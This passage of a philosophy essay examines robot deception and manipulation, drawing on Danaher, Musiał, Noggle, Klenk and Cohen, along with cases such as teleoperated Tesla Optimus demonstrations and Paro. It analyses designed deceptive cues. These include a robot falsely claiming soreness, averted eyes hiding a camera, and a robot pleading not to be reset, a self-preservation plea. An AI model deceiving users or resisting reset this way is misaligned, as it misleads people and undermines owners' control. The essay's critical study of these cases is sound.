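A and C draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour, and A is more satisfied with B when B's behaviour is less consistent. Musiał argues that even if A is wrong about love, it takes an explanation of B's behaviour to show this, such as why B avoids marriage. People also have to interpret behaviour before calling it complete or consistent, because they must decide which acts matter and how much.

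He therefore proposes that if a robot's behaviour has roughly the same best explanation as behaviour we accept as genuine in someone else, we should either accept the robot's as genuine too or reconsider the other case. The evidence for an explanation can include how the robot is built and what its designers intended.

Danaher had already accepted, in reply to Jilles Smids, that we can argue from behaviour to its best explanation as well as by analogy. Sven Nyholm had objected that we value friends for what goes on inside them, even if we learn of it through their behaviour. Danaher agreed that this matters but still held that behaviour is ultimately our only evidence of it.

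The consistency test can identify some false displays, so Musiał's claim that Danaher's approach cannot conceptualise them is too strong. The test exposes painted eyes, and it would expose a robot that complained of a bad back but kept lifting boxes at full speed for a week.

However, the test catches only careless fakes. A designer who notices the inconsistency could program the robot to move stiffly the next morning and avoid heavy boxes. By Danaher's standard, the soreness would then be closer to genuine, but most critics would say the deception had become more thorough. Musiał's approach handles this case better. A person moves stiffly because their muscles hurt, but the robot does so because somebody programmed it to be endearing, and the program fully explains its grimaces without reference to pain. Danaher is right that we usually have little besides behaviour to judge one another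 by, but with robots we often have the design documents too, and it would be strange to ignore them.

Musiał's principle also has a weakness. It lets people use whichever explanation or interpretation they find most plausible, so Turkle and Danaher could both apply it to the same robot and disagree. Musiał acknowledges that the principle gives no firm answer by itself.

### Emotion as coordination

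Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, also deny that robots' displays of emotion are false merely because they come from robots, but for a different reason. They trace Turkle's objection to Descartes. In the view we inherited from him, an emotion is a private event inside someone, and its outward expression is true only if it matches that event. A robot has no such inner event, so in this view every emotion it expresses must be false.

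Damiano and Dumouchel propose instead that emotion is a way for agents to coordinate. When one person frowns, another hesitates, and the hesitation changes the first person's mood. On this view, an expression helps produce both people's emotions rather than revealing a state one of them was already in. Some roboticists build on the same idea with an "affective loop," in which the robot and the user keep responding to each other's expressions. Damiano and Dumouchel say that people join in this exchange without first working out what the robot feels, so the exchange requires no false belief.

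Their example of harmless anthropomorphism is a friend who lends you a jigsaw (the tool) and warns that it is "a bit temperamental." You understand that you should handle it carefully, not that your friend thinks the saw has moods.

Danaher thinks people can be right or wrong about whether a robot has a capacity, depending on the robot's behaviour as a whole. By his account, Damiano and Dumouchel judge a cue by whether it helps the person and the robot coordinate.

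Their argument shows that people can respond to a robot's emotions without a false belief, but not that they usually do. They concede that anthropomorphic responses often lead to beliefs about mental states, which may be true or false. The five-year-old with the Furby had apparently formed such a belief. Engineers also design affective loops to make users feel increasingly involved, which doesn't always mean better coordination from the user's point of view.

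They are more persuasive when they argue against condemning every simulation as an imposture. A critic who does so makes the same complaint about a robot that helps autistic children practise social skills as about a sex robot with a "rape option," and so misses the moral difference between them. Coeckelbergh likewise suggests asking whether an emotional response suits its social setting instead of whether it is authentic. He notes that people happily engage with the emotions of artificial characters in films and games. But he advises designers who want people's trust today to avoid robots that seem deceptive.

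### Deception as a mismatch

Ciardo and colleagues offer a working definition in which deception arises from a mismatch between ordinary and scientific mental models of a robot at a particular level of analysis. The definition doesn't mention anyone's aims. In an exploratory study, they adapted a standard psychological test to find out how people understand a robot that was neither social nor humanoid. People easily attributed mental states to it, such as false beliefs, although the interaction was simple and nobody had told them a misleading story about it. The researchers treat this as provisional support and call for careful scrutiny of such results, including their own.

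An owner's model of a robot can be mistaken when compared with a scientific description at one level of analysis but not at another. Suppose a cleaning robot with an outdated map steers around a chair that someone has removed. Saying that the robot "believes" the chair is still there fairly describes how its software works, though nothing in a diagram of its circuits looks like a belief.

The definition is useful for experiments, because researchers can measure what people think about a robot and compare it with how the robot works. But it is too broad as an account of wrongdoing, because a maker who described a product honestly and gave it no misleading features would still count as deceiving any customer who guessed wrong. If people attribute beliefs even to a plain machine, robots may be inherently easy to misunderstand, but that doesn't make them inherently deceptive in Danaher's sense,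 which requires a cue that violates a norm and serves an ulterior end.

### The sore co-worker

In the third case, a robot that can't feel anything helps carry a couch and says it will be sore tomorrow, so a worried colleague stops it and asks someone else to help. Turkle would call this a false display because the robot can't feel soreness. Danaher might well agree, for a different reason. One remark is very little evidence, so he would want to know whether the robot slows down or protects a joint the next day. If it carries couches as easily as before, its behaviour is inconsistent and the remark was misleading. He and Turkle would disagree only about a more elaborate robot that kept acting sore.

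Damiano and Dumouchel's theory fits a wince better than it fits this remark, because the remark is a prediction about tomorrow, which can be false whatever effect it has today. The remark also fails as coordination, since a person ends up carrying a weight that the robot could have carried without discomfort. If the robot's motors had been overheating, the same words could have been a useful warning, like the one about the jigsaw. Musiał's approach would be to ask why the robot talks this way. If it does so because its designers wanted it to seem likeable, pain has no part in the explanation. Ciardo and colleagues' definition applies if the colleague thinks the robot can be sore and its engineers know that it can't.

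A case that is harder to judge comes from an online experiment in *When a feature becomes a bug* (Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues, 2026). A home robot is malfunctioning, and its manufacturer tells the owner to reset it, which will erase its memories. The robot pleads not to be deactivated. Danaher's caution has some force here, because if the plea were genuine, a reset could destroy something that matters. But heeding the plea means keeping a faulty machine in the house, and a manufacturer could program the same plea into a robot to stop its owner from cancelling a subscription.

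### Robots that only seem to act alone

Audiences often can't tell whether a robot is acting on its own. The best-known example is Tesla's presentation of its humanoid robot Optimus in October 2024. The facts about whether Optimus acted on its own came out over several days.

- **10 October.** Optimus robots poured drinks and mingled with guests at "We, Robot," a Tesla event in California. Culverhouse (2024), in *Tesla says ‘future is autonomous’ at We, Robot event*, reported the slogan in the headline. According to Mezha.Media (2024), Elon Musk told the audience that the robots could "do anything" but didn't mention that people were guiding them.
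- **11 October.** A guest posted a video of the robot bartender answering a question about remote control. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* quotes its reply: "Today, I am assisted by a human. I'm not yet fully autonomous."
- **12 October.** The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who had played charades with an Optimus, wrote that it was either the greatest robotics demonstration ever or mostly under remote control.
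- **15 October.** The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that employees stationed elsewhere had overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests. The robots had walked by themselves, using AI.

The guests who learned about the operators that evening seem to have done so by asking or guessing. One guest, quoted by Deseret News (2024), explained how they knew: "I asked." A year later, Fortune (2025) wrote that the company "did not advertise" the remote control. It also cited a Los Angeles Times report that Tesla may have used operators because Musk made a late request for the robots to appear.

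People disagreed about whether this was deceptive. Some critics said that Tesla had "misled millions," while TechSpot reported that many attendees didn't express disappointment or feel misled. Both could be right, because guests could question a robot, unlike people watching clips online. Under Danaher's definition, a robot that chats and mixes drinks at an event about autonomy gives a fairly clear signal that it is autonomous. Tesla also had an ulterior end, since The Star reported that the company meant the event to generate enthusiasm among investors. The norm condition is doubtful, because it isn't clear that people expect a prototype at a product show to work unaided. Musk's promises made that expectation more reasonable. He said that Optimus would be able to babysit children and "just be your friend," and someone could easily take the evening's conversations as a demonstration of that.

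The event also shows a limit of Danaher's behavioural tests. A robot with a skilled operator can describe your clothes, follow you with its gaze and understand a joke, so it passes tests of completeness and consistency that an autonomous robot might fail. Danaher could say that the understanding was genuine and belonged to the operator, and in his Cyrano question he himself asks whose motives a robot's signals serve. But the guests could see only the robot's behaviour. They could tell from it that someone or something understood charades, but not who or what. To find out, they needed an explanation of the behaviour, as Musiał would have expected.

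Later demonstrations varied in how much they disclosed. In October 2025 Musk said that the movements in a video of Optimus practising martial arts were "AI, not tele-operated", according to Fortune. At the IFA electronics fair in September 2026, humanoid robots boxed and danced in shows that went viral. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026) reported that people were operating almost all of them with handheld controllers. Spider's Web's *Pokazali "robota" przyszłości. Bardzo szybko musieli się tłumaczyć* (2026) reported that a presentation three months before the fair used a person in a head-to-toe elastane suit instead of a robot, and that its organisers soon had to explain themselves.

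Online videos are often no clearer about whether a person is steering the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known website, checked ten promotional videos by six robot makers on 28 October 2026. Three, all by the company Figure, had a statement that the robot was autonomous, and one had partial labels. Five had no such information, and the site couldn't check the tenth. None indicated when a person was steering. Neither the presence nor the absence of an autonomy label proves whether there was an operator. The Chinese company Unitree labels some of its posts "Fully Autonomous" but left the launch of its newest robot unlabelled, so viewers can't tell whether the omission means anything.

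Tesla showed Optimus in London on 5 and 6 December 2026. Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) quotes the event page, which advertised a "real-life Optimus robot." Visitors could learn from this phrase that they would meet a physical machine, but not who would be controlling it.

### The operator as a hidden observer

The household robot NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, brings remote operation into people's homes. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that it would reach American homes in late 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik wrote that it wouldn't be fully autonomous at first and that control by operators raised doubts about privacy. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot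 already on sale and controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

Anyone who read this coverage before ordering a NEO knew about the operators, so its buyers are in a better position than the people who saw clips of Optimus. But many more people will have seen NEO only in advertising. Token Runner counted over 69 million impressions for 1X's post of its launch video, and the post's text didn't say whether the robot was acting on its own.

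Presenting such a robot as autonomous also hides an observer, because operators have to see a room to steer a robot around it. The operator of a NEO that is tidying a bedroom sees the bedroom and anyone who walks in. With the cleaning robot in the holiday house, nobody mentioned the camera, but the robot did nothing to suggest that no one was watching. A robot that appears to steer itself does suggest this, because it doesn't seem to need an operator who can see the room.

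Telling the buyer isn't enough to correct the impression. Visitors may have read nothing about the robot, and even an owner who knows that operators sometimes take over may not know whether one is watching now. At the Tesla event, the robot told a guest that a person was "assisting" it, but TechSpot noticed that the voice stumbled over the word "autonomous" and took this as a sign that a human was speaking. If so, the answer left out that the guest was already talking to that person, who was speaking as the robot.

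People may also tell a robot things because they think no one else is listening. Jonathan, a 74-year-old in one of Turkle's nursing home studies, kept a robotic baby doll in his room and wished it were smarter, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said. If an operator had been speaking through the doll, Jonathan would have been confiding in a person, which he wanted to avoid.

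## Whether hiding or false display is manipulation

"Manipulation" can mean two things here. Manipulating the truth means altering the information someone gets, for example by leaving out an awkward fact. Manipulating a person means influencing what they believe, feel or do in some faulty way that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. People often do the first in order to do the second, but either can happen without the other. A compulsive liar may distort the truth without wanting anything from his listeners, and a mother can make her daughter feel guilty by mentioning only facts they both know.

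### Manipulating the information

The clearest account of the first meaning is Information Manipulation Theory, which the communication scholar Steven McCornack published in 1992. According to doc.surf's *Information Manipulation Theory*, an online encyclopedia article, McCornack had first described messages by only two features, the amount of information in them and how distorted it was. On his supervisor's advice he reanalysed his data with Grice's four categories of conversational norm and found an almost perfect fit. His theory is that messages deceive people when they covertly violate these norms. A robot could violate each one when someone asks it about itself:

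- Quantity (give enough information): a guest asks what the robot does, and it says that it cleans the floors, without mentioning that it also films them.
- Quality (say what is true): a robot that can't feel anything says that it will be sore tomorrow.
- Relation (stay relevant): a guest asks whether the robot is recording, and it replies that the household's privacy matters to it.
- Manner (be clear): a visitor asks whether someone is controlling the robot, and it describes its "hybrid autonomy stack with distributed supervisory input."

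The violation has to be covert. A robot that says it isn't allowed to discuss its sensors also gives less information than the guest wants, but the guest knows this and can ask the host.

Grice's theory explains misleading answers better than silence, because its norms apply to people who are having a conversation, and the guest in the holiday house may never exchange a word with the cleaning robot. We also learn little from the theory about what the speaker wants. A designer might give a robot a false life story as a joke, or to make lonely customers buy accessories for it, and both would violate the norm of quality in the same way. To distinguish these cases, we need an account of manipulation.

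### What it means to manipulate a person

Robert Noggle, who has written about manipulation since the 1990s, surveys the competing accounts of it in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026).

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. On a strict reading, this means producing behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation, as people imagine a subliminal "Drink Coke" message would. Flattery, nagging and guilt trips wouldn't qualify, because their targets still deliberate. On a loose reading, it means any non-rational influence, which makes dressing up for a job interview manipulative. Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by arguing that manipulators exploit people's reasoning rather than bypass it. In his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons for action,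 so that those efforts fall short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a difficulty for such accounts, because "reasons" could mean the reasons a person actually has or only those they can see.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits "decision-making vulnerabilities," meaning weaknesses in how a person decides. An influence is covert, or hidden, if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Deception is one way to manipulate someone. For example, someone might get their partner to clean the house by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. Other ways include playing on emotions and exploiting cognitive biases, which are unreliable mental shortcuts.

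Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that this makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices. On this view, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it, but he would have been manipulating a less observant buyer by doing the same thing. Susser and colleagues would call this a failed attempt at manipulation. That description is reasonable if the buyer walks away, but strange if the buyer sees what the salesman is doing and still buys the car out of pride.

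Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives the best-known version of the view that manipulation is trickery. He compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate and draw attention to what matters. To manipulate someone is to try, successfully or not, to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals. Deliberately leaving out a relevant fact also counts, as when a charity doesn't tell donors how much of their money pays its administrators.

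In Noggle's account, the relevant ideals are the ones the influencer accepts. Suppose that two designers each program a robot to plead not to be switched off. The first thinks that the robot feels nothing. The second, persuaded by Danaher's ethical behaviourism, thinks that a robot which behaves this consistently deserves pity. Oddly, only the first designer is manipulating the robot's owner, although the two robots behave identically. Noggle accepts similar results elsewhere. He says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone but may be doing something worse.

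Nagging and emotional blackmail don't fit the trickery account well, because they may not involve a trick. Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, though most who write about such pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite pressure and trickery by arguing that both induce mistakes, since someone who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement. This doesn't seem true of every case, because the patient may sensibly judge that a good relationship with the doctor is worth taking the drug for.

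Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. He says that someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if

- they aim to get the person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- they disregard whether this method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator can use good arguments, but chooses them only because they work. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who makes a sound case for protecting the environment, though he doesn't care about it, and wins the election. The voters believe something true for good reasons, so it is hard to say which of Noggle's ideals they fall short of. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A manipulator similarly doesn't care whether his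 influence helps people see what reasons they have.

This definition is very broad. Under it, parents often manipulate small children. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. Many of a social robot's cues would also count as manipulation. If a company gives its robot large eyes because customers then keep the robot longer, it isn't trying to show them why they should keep it.

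Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will cover every case of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen describes manipulation in his 2025 book as operating a person like a mechanism, and says that an influence can resemble this more or less closely. The resemblance is closer, for example, when the influencer exploits psychological weaknesses, hides what they are doing or departs from what people expect in the situation.

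### Whether manipulation has to be deceptive

Radim Bělohrad thinks that all manipulation is deceptive, Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville think that all deception is manipulative, and Cohen thinks that the two only partly overlap. If Bělohrad is right, a robot manufacturer would have a complete defence against a charge of manipulation if it could prove that it had deceived nobody.

Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulators deceive people about their intentions. Cohen reconstructs the argument in two steps: manipulators are never open about their intentions, and this lack of openness deceives people by giving them false beliefs about the manipulator's state of mind. Cohen rejects both steps. He uses the shelf example against the second, since the woman hides her motive from her neighbour without deceiving him.

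Against the first step, he describes a mother who objects to her daughter's decision by reminding her how hard it was to bring her up. The daughter knows that the matter is trivial and none of her mother's business, and she sees exactly what her mother is doing, but it works anyway. Bělohrad replies that we should ask whether the manipulator could state her intentions explicitly, not whether the victim can guess them. He also replies that an influence someone sees through but can't resist is really coercion.

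Cohen answers the second reply with the example of drug companies that send attractive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives have come and prescribe more of the company's drugs anyway, but nobody would say that the company coerced them. This example is convincing, and so is that of the mother, who may want the matter to look more serious than it is but doesn't fool her daughter. Similarly, the owner of a home robot may know that it feels nothing and that its manufacturer scripted its whimpering, and still find the sound too distressing to cancel the subscription. The manufacturer could then plausibly deny deceiving the owner, but not manipulating them.

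Cohen answers Bělohrad's first reply by pointing to the example of open-label placebos, which are pills with no active ingredient that doctors give to patients while telling them so. Studies suggest that the pills can still help. Cohen cites several publications from 2018, including a randomised trial in people with allergic rhinitis. He concludes that a manipulator can be completely explicit and still succeed.

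But it isn't clear that the doctor is manipulating anyone. The doctor gives the patient a good reason to take the pill, which is that it may relieve their symptoms, and doesn't try to induce a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. This wouldn't normally be manipulation on either Noggle's or Klenk's account. Open-label placebos show that a non-rational influence can keep working after someone has explained it. That is useful for thinking about robots, but the example of the mother is better evidence against Bělohrad.

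### Blue pills and soft voices

Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, also argues that someone can manipulate people into a false belief without deceiving them. In one example, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with tranquillity. Customers wrongly come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which contain the same drug. In another example, someone selling a house makes it smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value.

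He contrasts these with Kant's packed bag. People conventionally take packing to mean that someone is about to travel, so it conveys a message that can be false, while the colour blue conveys no such message. He argues that deception gives a person's judgement false content, whereas this type of manipulation interferes with how the judgement works.

Cohen's conclusion depends on narrowing the definition of deception. Under the traditional definition, intentionally causing a false belief counts as deception, and the company does that if it chooses blue to make customers overrate its pills. He supports the narrower definition by saying that the examples are legitimate marketing, which they couldn't be if they were deceptive. But people accept some deceptive practices, such as bluffing in poker. His placebo evidence also weakens the example, because if a blue pill calms people better than an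 orange one, the customers' belief may be true.

Cohen adds that pills have to be some colour, and a manufacturer could say the same about a robot's voice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a good answer to a similar argument about "nudges," small changes to how people encounter a choice. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, a robot that talks must have some voice, but its maker can still do wrong by choosing the one that best persuades lonely people to spend money.

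Cohen's line between deception and manipulation separates two types of robot cue, even if the line is in the wrong place. Averted eyes convey a definite message, as the packed bag does. A soft voice or a rounded body is more like the blue pill, because it makes a robot seem kind without conveying anything as definite as "I care about you." Danaher's definition of deception would also be hard to apply to a soft voice, since it requires a signal to violate a norm that people associate with that signal.

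### Whether deception has to be manipulative

Krstić and Saville accept that open manipulation isn't deceptive, but think deception is simply covert, purposeful manipulation. Unlike Cohen, they deny that manipulators have to interfere with their victims' reasoning. Klenk retells their example from the Second World War. Japanese propagandists promised black American soldiers good treatment if they defected. The propagandists knew that these soldiers wouldn't believe them, but hoped that white soldiers wouldn't realise this and would begin to distrust their black comrades. The Americans eventually withdrew the black units. Nobody had to reason badly for this to work, because it was enough for soldiers to be unsure what others believed. Klenk concludes that the propagandists manipulated the Americans without deceiving them.

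Cohen offers two main counterexamples to the claim that all deception is manipulative. In one, a man called Larry makes up stories for pleasure when people expect the truth, and doesn't care how they react. Cohen says Larry deceives people but doesn't manipulate them, because he isn't trying to influence anyone. But under the traditional definition, Larry isn't deceiving anyone either, since he doesn't intend to cause false beliefs. The example also conflicts with Cohen's 2018 description of deception as intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood.

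The other example is better. A passer-by asks a man in a bad mood whether the street leads to the market. The man knows, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He is deceiving the passer-by, because he intends them to believe something false. But he pays no attention to how they think and isn't trying to use them for any scheme. Noggle would still call this manipulation, because it is an attempt to induce a false belief. Cohen argues that it isn't, based on how manipulation typically looks and feels, but he admits that this isn't a decisive proof.

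Overt guilt trips are strong evidence that manipulation needn't be deceptive. The evidence that deception needn't be manipulative is weaker, because whether the case of the man at the crossing counts as manipulation depends on how demanding one's definition is. So Cohen is right about at least the first point, which is the one a manufacturer accused of manipulation would care about.

Cohen also concludes from the man at the crossing that misleading someone without lying may be more manipulative than lying to them. A plain lie needs no insight into the listener, whereas someone who misleads without lying has to work out how the other person will interpret a hint or gesture. If so, a robot that turns its eyes away is a clearer case of manipulation than one that answers "no" when someone asks whether it is recording, because the first robot's designers must have thought about how people respond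 to gaze.

### The four cases

The table applies the accounts to the four running cases. It uses the strict version of bypassing reason, and it assumes that someone designed the cue or kept quiet on purpose. Whether influence that nobody intended can be manipulation is a separate question.

| Case | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Careless influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
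| Robot with averted eyes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cleaning robot in the holiday house | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Sore co-worker | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Remotely controlled robot | No | Disputed | Yes | No | Disputed |

Whether the averted eyes bypass reason depends on how people respond to them. Someone who relaxes automatically when a pair of eyes turns away may not be deliberating at all, while someone who thinks "it isn't looking, so I can get changed" is reasoning from a false premise. Renzo's version avoids this problem because it counts both cases as manipulation if the designers wanted to stop people from acting on their reasons to cover up or leave the room.

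The disputes about the cleaning robot concern what the host wants. A host can film people without trying to change what they do, so a hidden camera is not in itself a hidden influence. Suppose the host tells nobody about the camera because the recordings are useful and the subject is awkward, and doesn't care what guests think or do. Noggle's account might still apply if the host deliberately keeps a relevant fact from the guests, but Klenk's would not, because the host isn't trying to bring about any thought, feeling or action in them.

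If the host keeps quiet because guests would otherwise cancel, the host is using their ignorance to get them to stay, which is manipulation in both Noggle's and Klenk's accounts. Susser and colleagues would have to say which decision-making vulnerability the host is exploiting, since not knowing about a camera isn't a weakness in how someone decides. Their example of the partner who cleans the house has the same problem, because cleaning before a visit is a rational response to what the partner believes. But they call that case manipulation, so they should probably say the same about this host.

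Suppose the designers added the sore co-worker's remark to make people like the robot. On Klenk's account, the remark is then clearly manipulative, because it wins affection without showing anyone a reason to like the robot. On the trickery and hidden-influence accounts, the answer depends on how the designers expected people to take the remark. They were manipulating people if they wanted sympathy that they considered misplaced, but not if they meant the remark as an obvious joke, since then they weren't trying to induce a false belief or hiding anything. The complaint may also pressure the worker, who would feel uncomfortable letting the robot continue even though it hasn't asked to stop. None of this means that the designers manipulated anyone into carrying the couch, since they weren't aiming at that.

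A company that deliberately presents a remotely controlled robot as acting alone is trying to make people believe something it knows to be false, which is trickery. It is less clear whether this is also hidden influence, because the audience doesn't know about the operator but does know that a product demonstration is meant to impress it. Klenk would ask whether the company cares if the demonstration shows people good reasons to admire the robot. The demonstration can show some, such as the quality of the robot's hands, and the company may have chosen it for that purpose. But the operator's skill is not a reason to admire the robot's software.

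### When the false belief changes nothing

Suppose the robot turns its eyes away from two people in different rooms while its concealed camera films them both. The first thinks nobody is watching and undresses. The second thinks so too, but is reading a book and would have kept reading even if they had known about the camera. The robot has deceived both people, but has it also manipulated the second?

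Noggle counts this as manipulation, because making someone's beliefs worse, or trying to, is enough. Klenk's definition includes getting someone to "do, think, or feel" something, so he would agree if the designers wanted people to think that the robot had stopped looking. Susser and colleagues would probably disagree, because they define manipulation as influence on decision-making and the reader hasn't decided anything differently, though they could call it attempted manipulation.

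We can separate what the manipulator does from what happens to the victim. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way, and he extends this to beliefs and feelings. Iago manipulates Othello into believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful. Even if the belief were true, Othello could complain about how he came to have it. The reader can make a similar complaint about believing that the robot wasn't looking, without showing that the belief had any effect.

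The reader's case should therefore count as manipulation of a belief, though not of behaviour. The designers did the same thing to both people, and it was luck that one of them was reading. The first person suffered greater harm, because the camera recorded something they would otherwise have kept private. This is a reason to treat the consequences differently, but not to say that the designers manipulated only the first person.

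### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Calling something manipulation usually implies criticism, but few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most people would consider this justified.

Philosophers disagree about what such examples show. If manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh it. The interrogator should then use honest persuasion if it would work equally well. If manipulation is only "prima facie" wrong, we should presume that it is wrong, but sometimes the presumption fails and there is no moral reason against it. The philosopher Marcia Baron combines these views. On her view, misdirection in a game isn't wrong at all, so nobody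 should mind if a football-playing robot looks left and kicks right. In other cases manipulation is wrong to some degree, but there may be a good enough reason for it.

Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people constantly use it to calm one another's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. This is partly a disagreement about words. A definition that counts more kinds of harmless behaviour as manipulation supports a weaker presumption that manipulation is wrong. Under Klenk's broad definition, finding that a robot's designers manipulate people is a reason to ask further questions, while under Noggle's 1996 account it is already a criticism. Bělohrad thinks manipulation is prima facie wrong because it is deceptive, but that argument doesn't apply to any manipulation that isn't deceptive.

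A common explanation for why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Susser and colleagues consider this the deeper harm of manipulation, though they allow that a greater benefit might justify it. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that people can remain fully autonomous while being manipulated, so researchers need evidence that a technology has reduced anyone's autonomy.

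Sophie Gibert offers a simpler explanation, arguing that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some independent right. This works well for the holiday house, where guests can object to the invasion of their privacy whether or not the host was trying to influence them. It is harder to apply to the owner who knows that the whimpering robot feels nothing and keeps paying for it. The manufacturer hasn't lied to or spied on this owner, who is free to cancel. Gibert would have to find another right that the manufacturer has violated or accept that the manufacturer has done nothing wrong. Renzo could say that the manufacturer is using the owner's compassion, which normally helps people respond to real suffering, to get the owner to pay for something they have no good reason to keep.

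## Whether deception requires intent, and who answers for it

People often form false beliefs about robots without any designer intending it. A company may give a toy big eyes because children like them, and a child may conclude that the toy is alive. Philosophers disagree about whether the company has deceived the child. It is also unclear who is to blame when several companies helped build the robot, or when the robot says something false about itself that nobody wrote.

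### Paro

Paro is a fur-covered robot that looks like a baby seal and reacts to touch. Care homes use it as therapy for older people. Its manufacturer wanted it to remind people of a pet and relieve their stress, and didn't intend anyone to mistake it for a real seal. Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, responded to a set of British principles for robotics, one of which is that robots shouldn't have deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper hold that deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and therefore that Paro deceives nobody. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that Paro's looks and behaviour give some people the illusion that it can think or feel, and that this is deception whether or not anyone intended it.

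Sorell and Draper disagree with the Sharkeys about whether deception requires intent and about which false belief matters. A woman who knows that Paro is a machine may still believe that it enjoys her company. Under Sorell and Draper's standard she isn't deceived, because she doesn't think Paro is a seal, while the Sharkeys would say that she is. But someone could require intent and still call Paro deceptive, if its designers wanted her to believe that it likes her. So the fact that few people take Paro for a real animal does little to settle whether it deceives them.

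The two sides also disagree about when deception is wrong. According to the Sharkeys, Sorell and Draper think deceiving someone with a robot is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate that person into serving the deceiver's interests. The Sharkeys themselves think whether it is wrong depends on the likely effects on individuals and society. People who believe a robot cares about them may neglect their friends, and their relatives may visit less if they believe it too. People who overrate a robot's understanding may leave it in charge of children, even though it can't tell a child using scissors for a craft project from one poking them into a toaster.

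Each test misses cases that the other catches. Suppose a company sincerely thinks babies will benefit from a robot nanny that seems to love them, but the babies fail to bond with their parents. Sorell and Draper would find no wrongful deception. Suppose instead that a company tricks customers into thinking its robot is fond of them so that they will buy it accessories, and they enjoy the accessories and come to no harm. The Sharkeys' test gives little reason to object. It seems sensible to use likely harm to decide whether a robot should be on sale, and intent to decide how to judge the people who made it.

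Likely harm is hard to measure, though. Leaving babies with robots as an experiment would be unethical, so the Sharkeys rely on indirect evidence, such as studies of children in Romanian orphanages and of monkeys that Harry Harlow left alone with "mothers" of wire or cloth. They admit that much of what they say about children is speculative.

### Mistakes, mimicry and dolls

The Sharkeys argue that deception needs no intent, citing the philosopher Sissela Bok, animal behaviour and dolls. Bok holds that people who say something false aren't lying if they believe it, though deception may still result, for example because they are misinformed, tired, inarticulate or delusional. Some ordinary uses of "deceive" fit this view, since we say that appearances deceive. But if a stranger honestly tells you the wrong time for a train, you would more naturally say that you were both mistaken than that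 the stranger deceived you, which is consistent with the traditional definition that Mahon gives. Bok shows that some philosophers use the word more widely, but not that the narrower use is wrong.

Animals are better evidence that deception can happen without intent. A butterfly that birds could safely eat may have the markings of one that they can't, so birds avoid it. The butterfly has no intentions about birds, but it would be misleading to call their avoidance just a mistake, because the markings spread by fooling birds. By contrast, a bird that takes a crooked stick for a snake has only made a mistake, since fooling birds isn't why the stick is crooked. The Sharkeys call cases like the butterfly's "functional deception", a term they borrow from Don Fallis and P. J. Lewis.

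The Sharkeys think a robot deceives people whenever its looks or behaviour create an illusion. However, the butterfly example supports a narrower view, that the illusion must also help explain why the robot looks or behaves that way. Paro would meet this condition if its makers had tried several sounds and kept the ones that convinced patients it was happy, but not if they had kept sounds that soothe people in the way a recording of waves does.

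Danaher takes a similar position. He agrees with the biologist Robert Trivers that a definition limited to conscious deception leaves out the much larger category of unconscious deception. But Danaher also requires deception to serve an ulterior end, so he doesn't count an illusion that serves nobody's purposes as deception.

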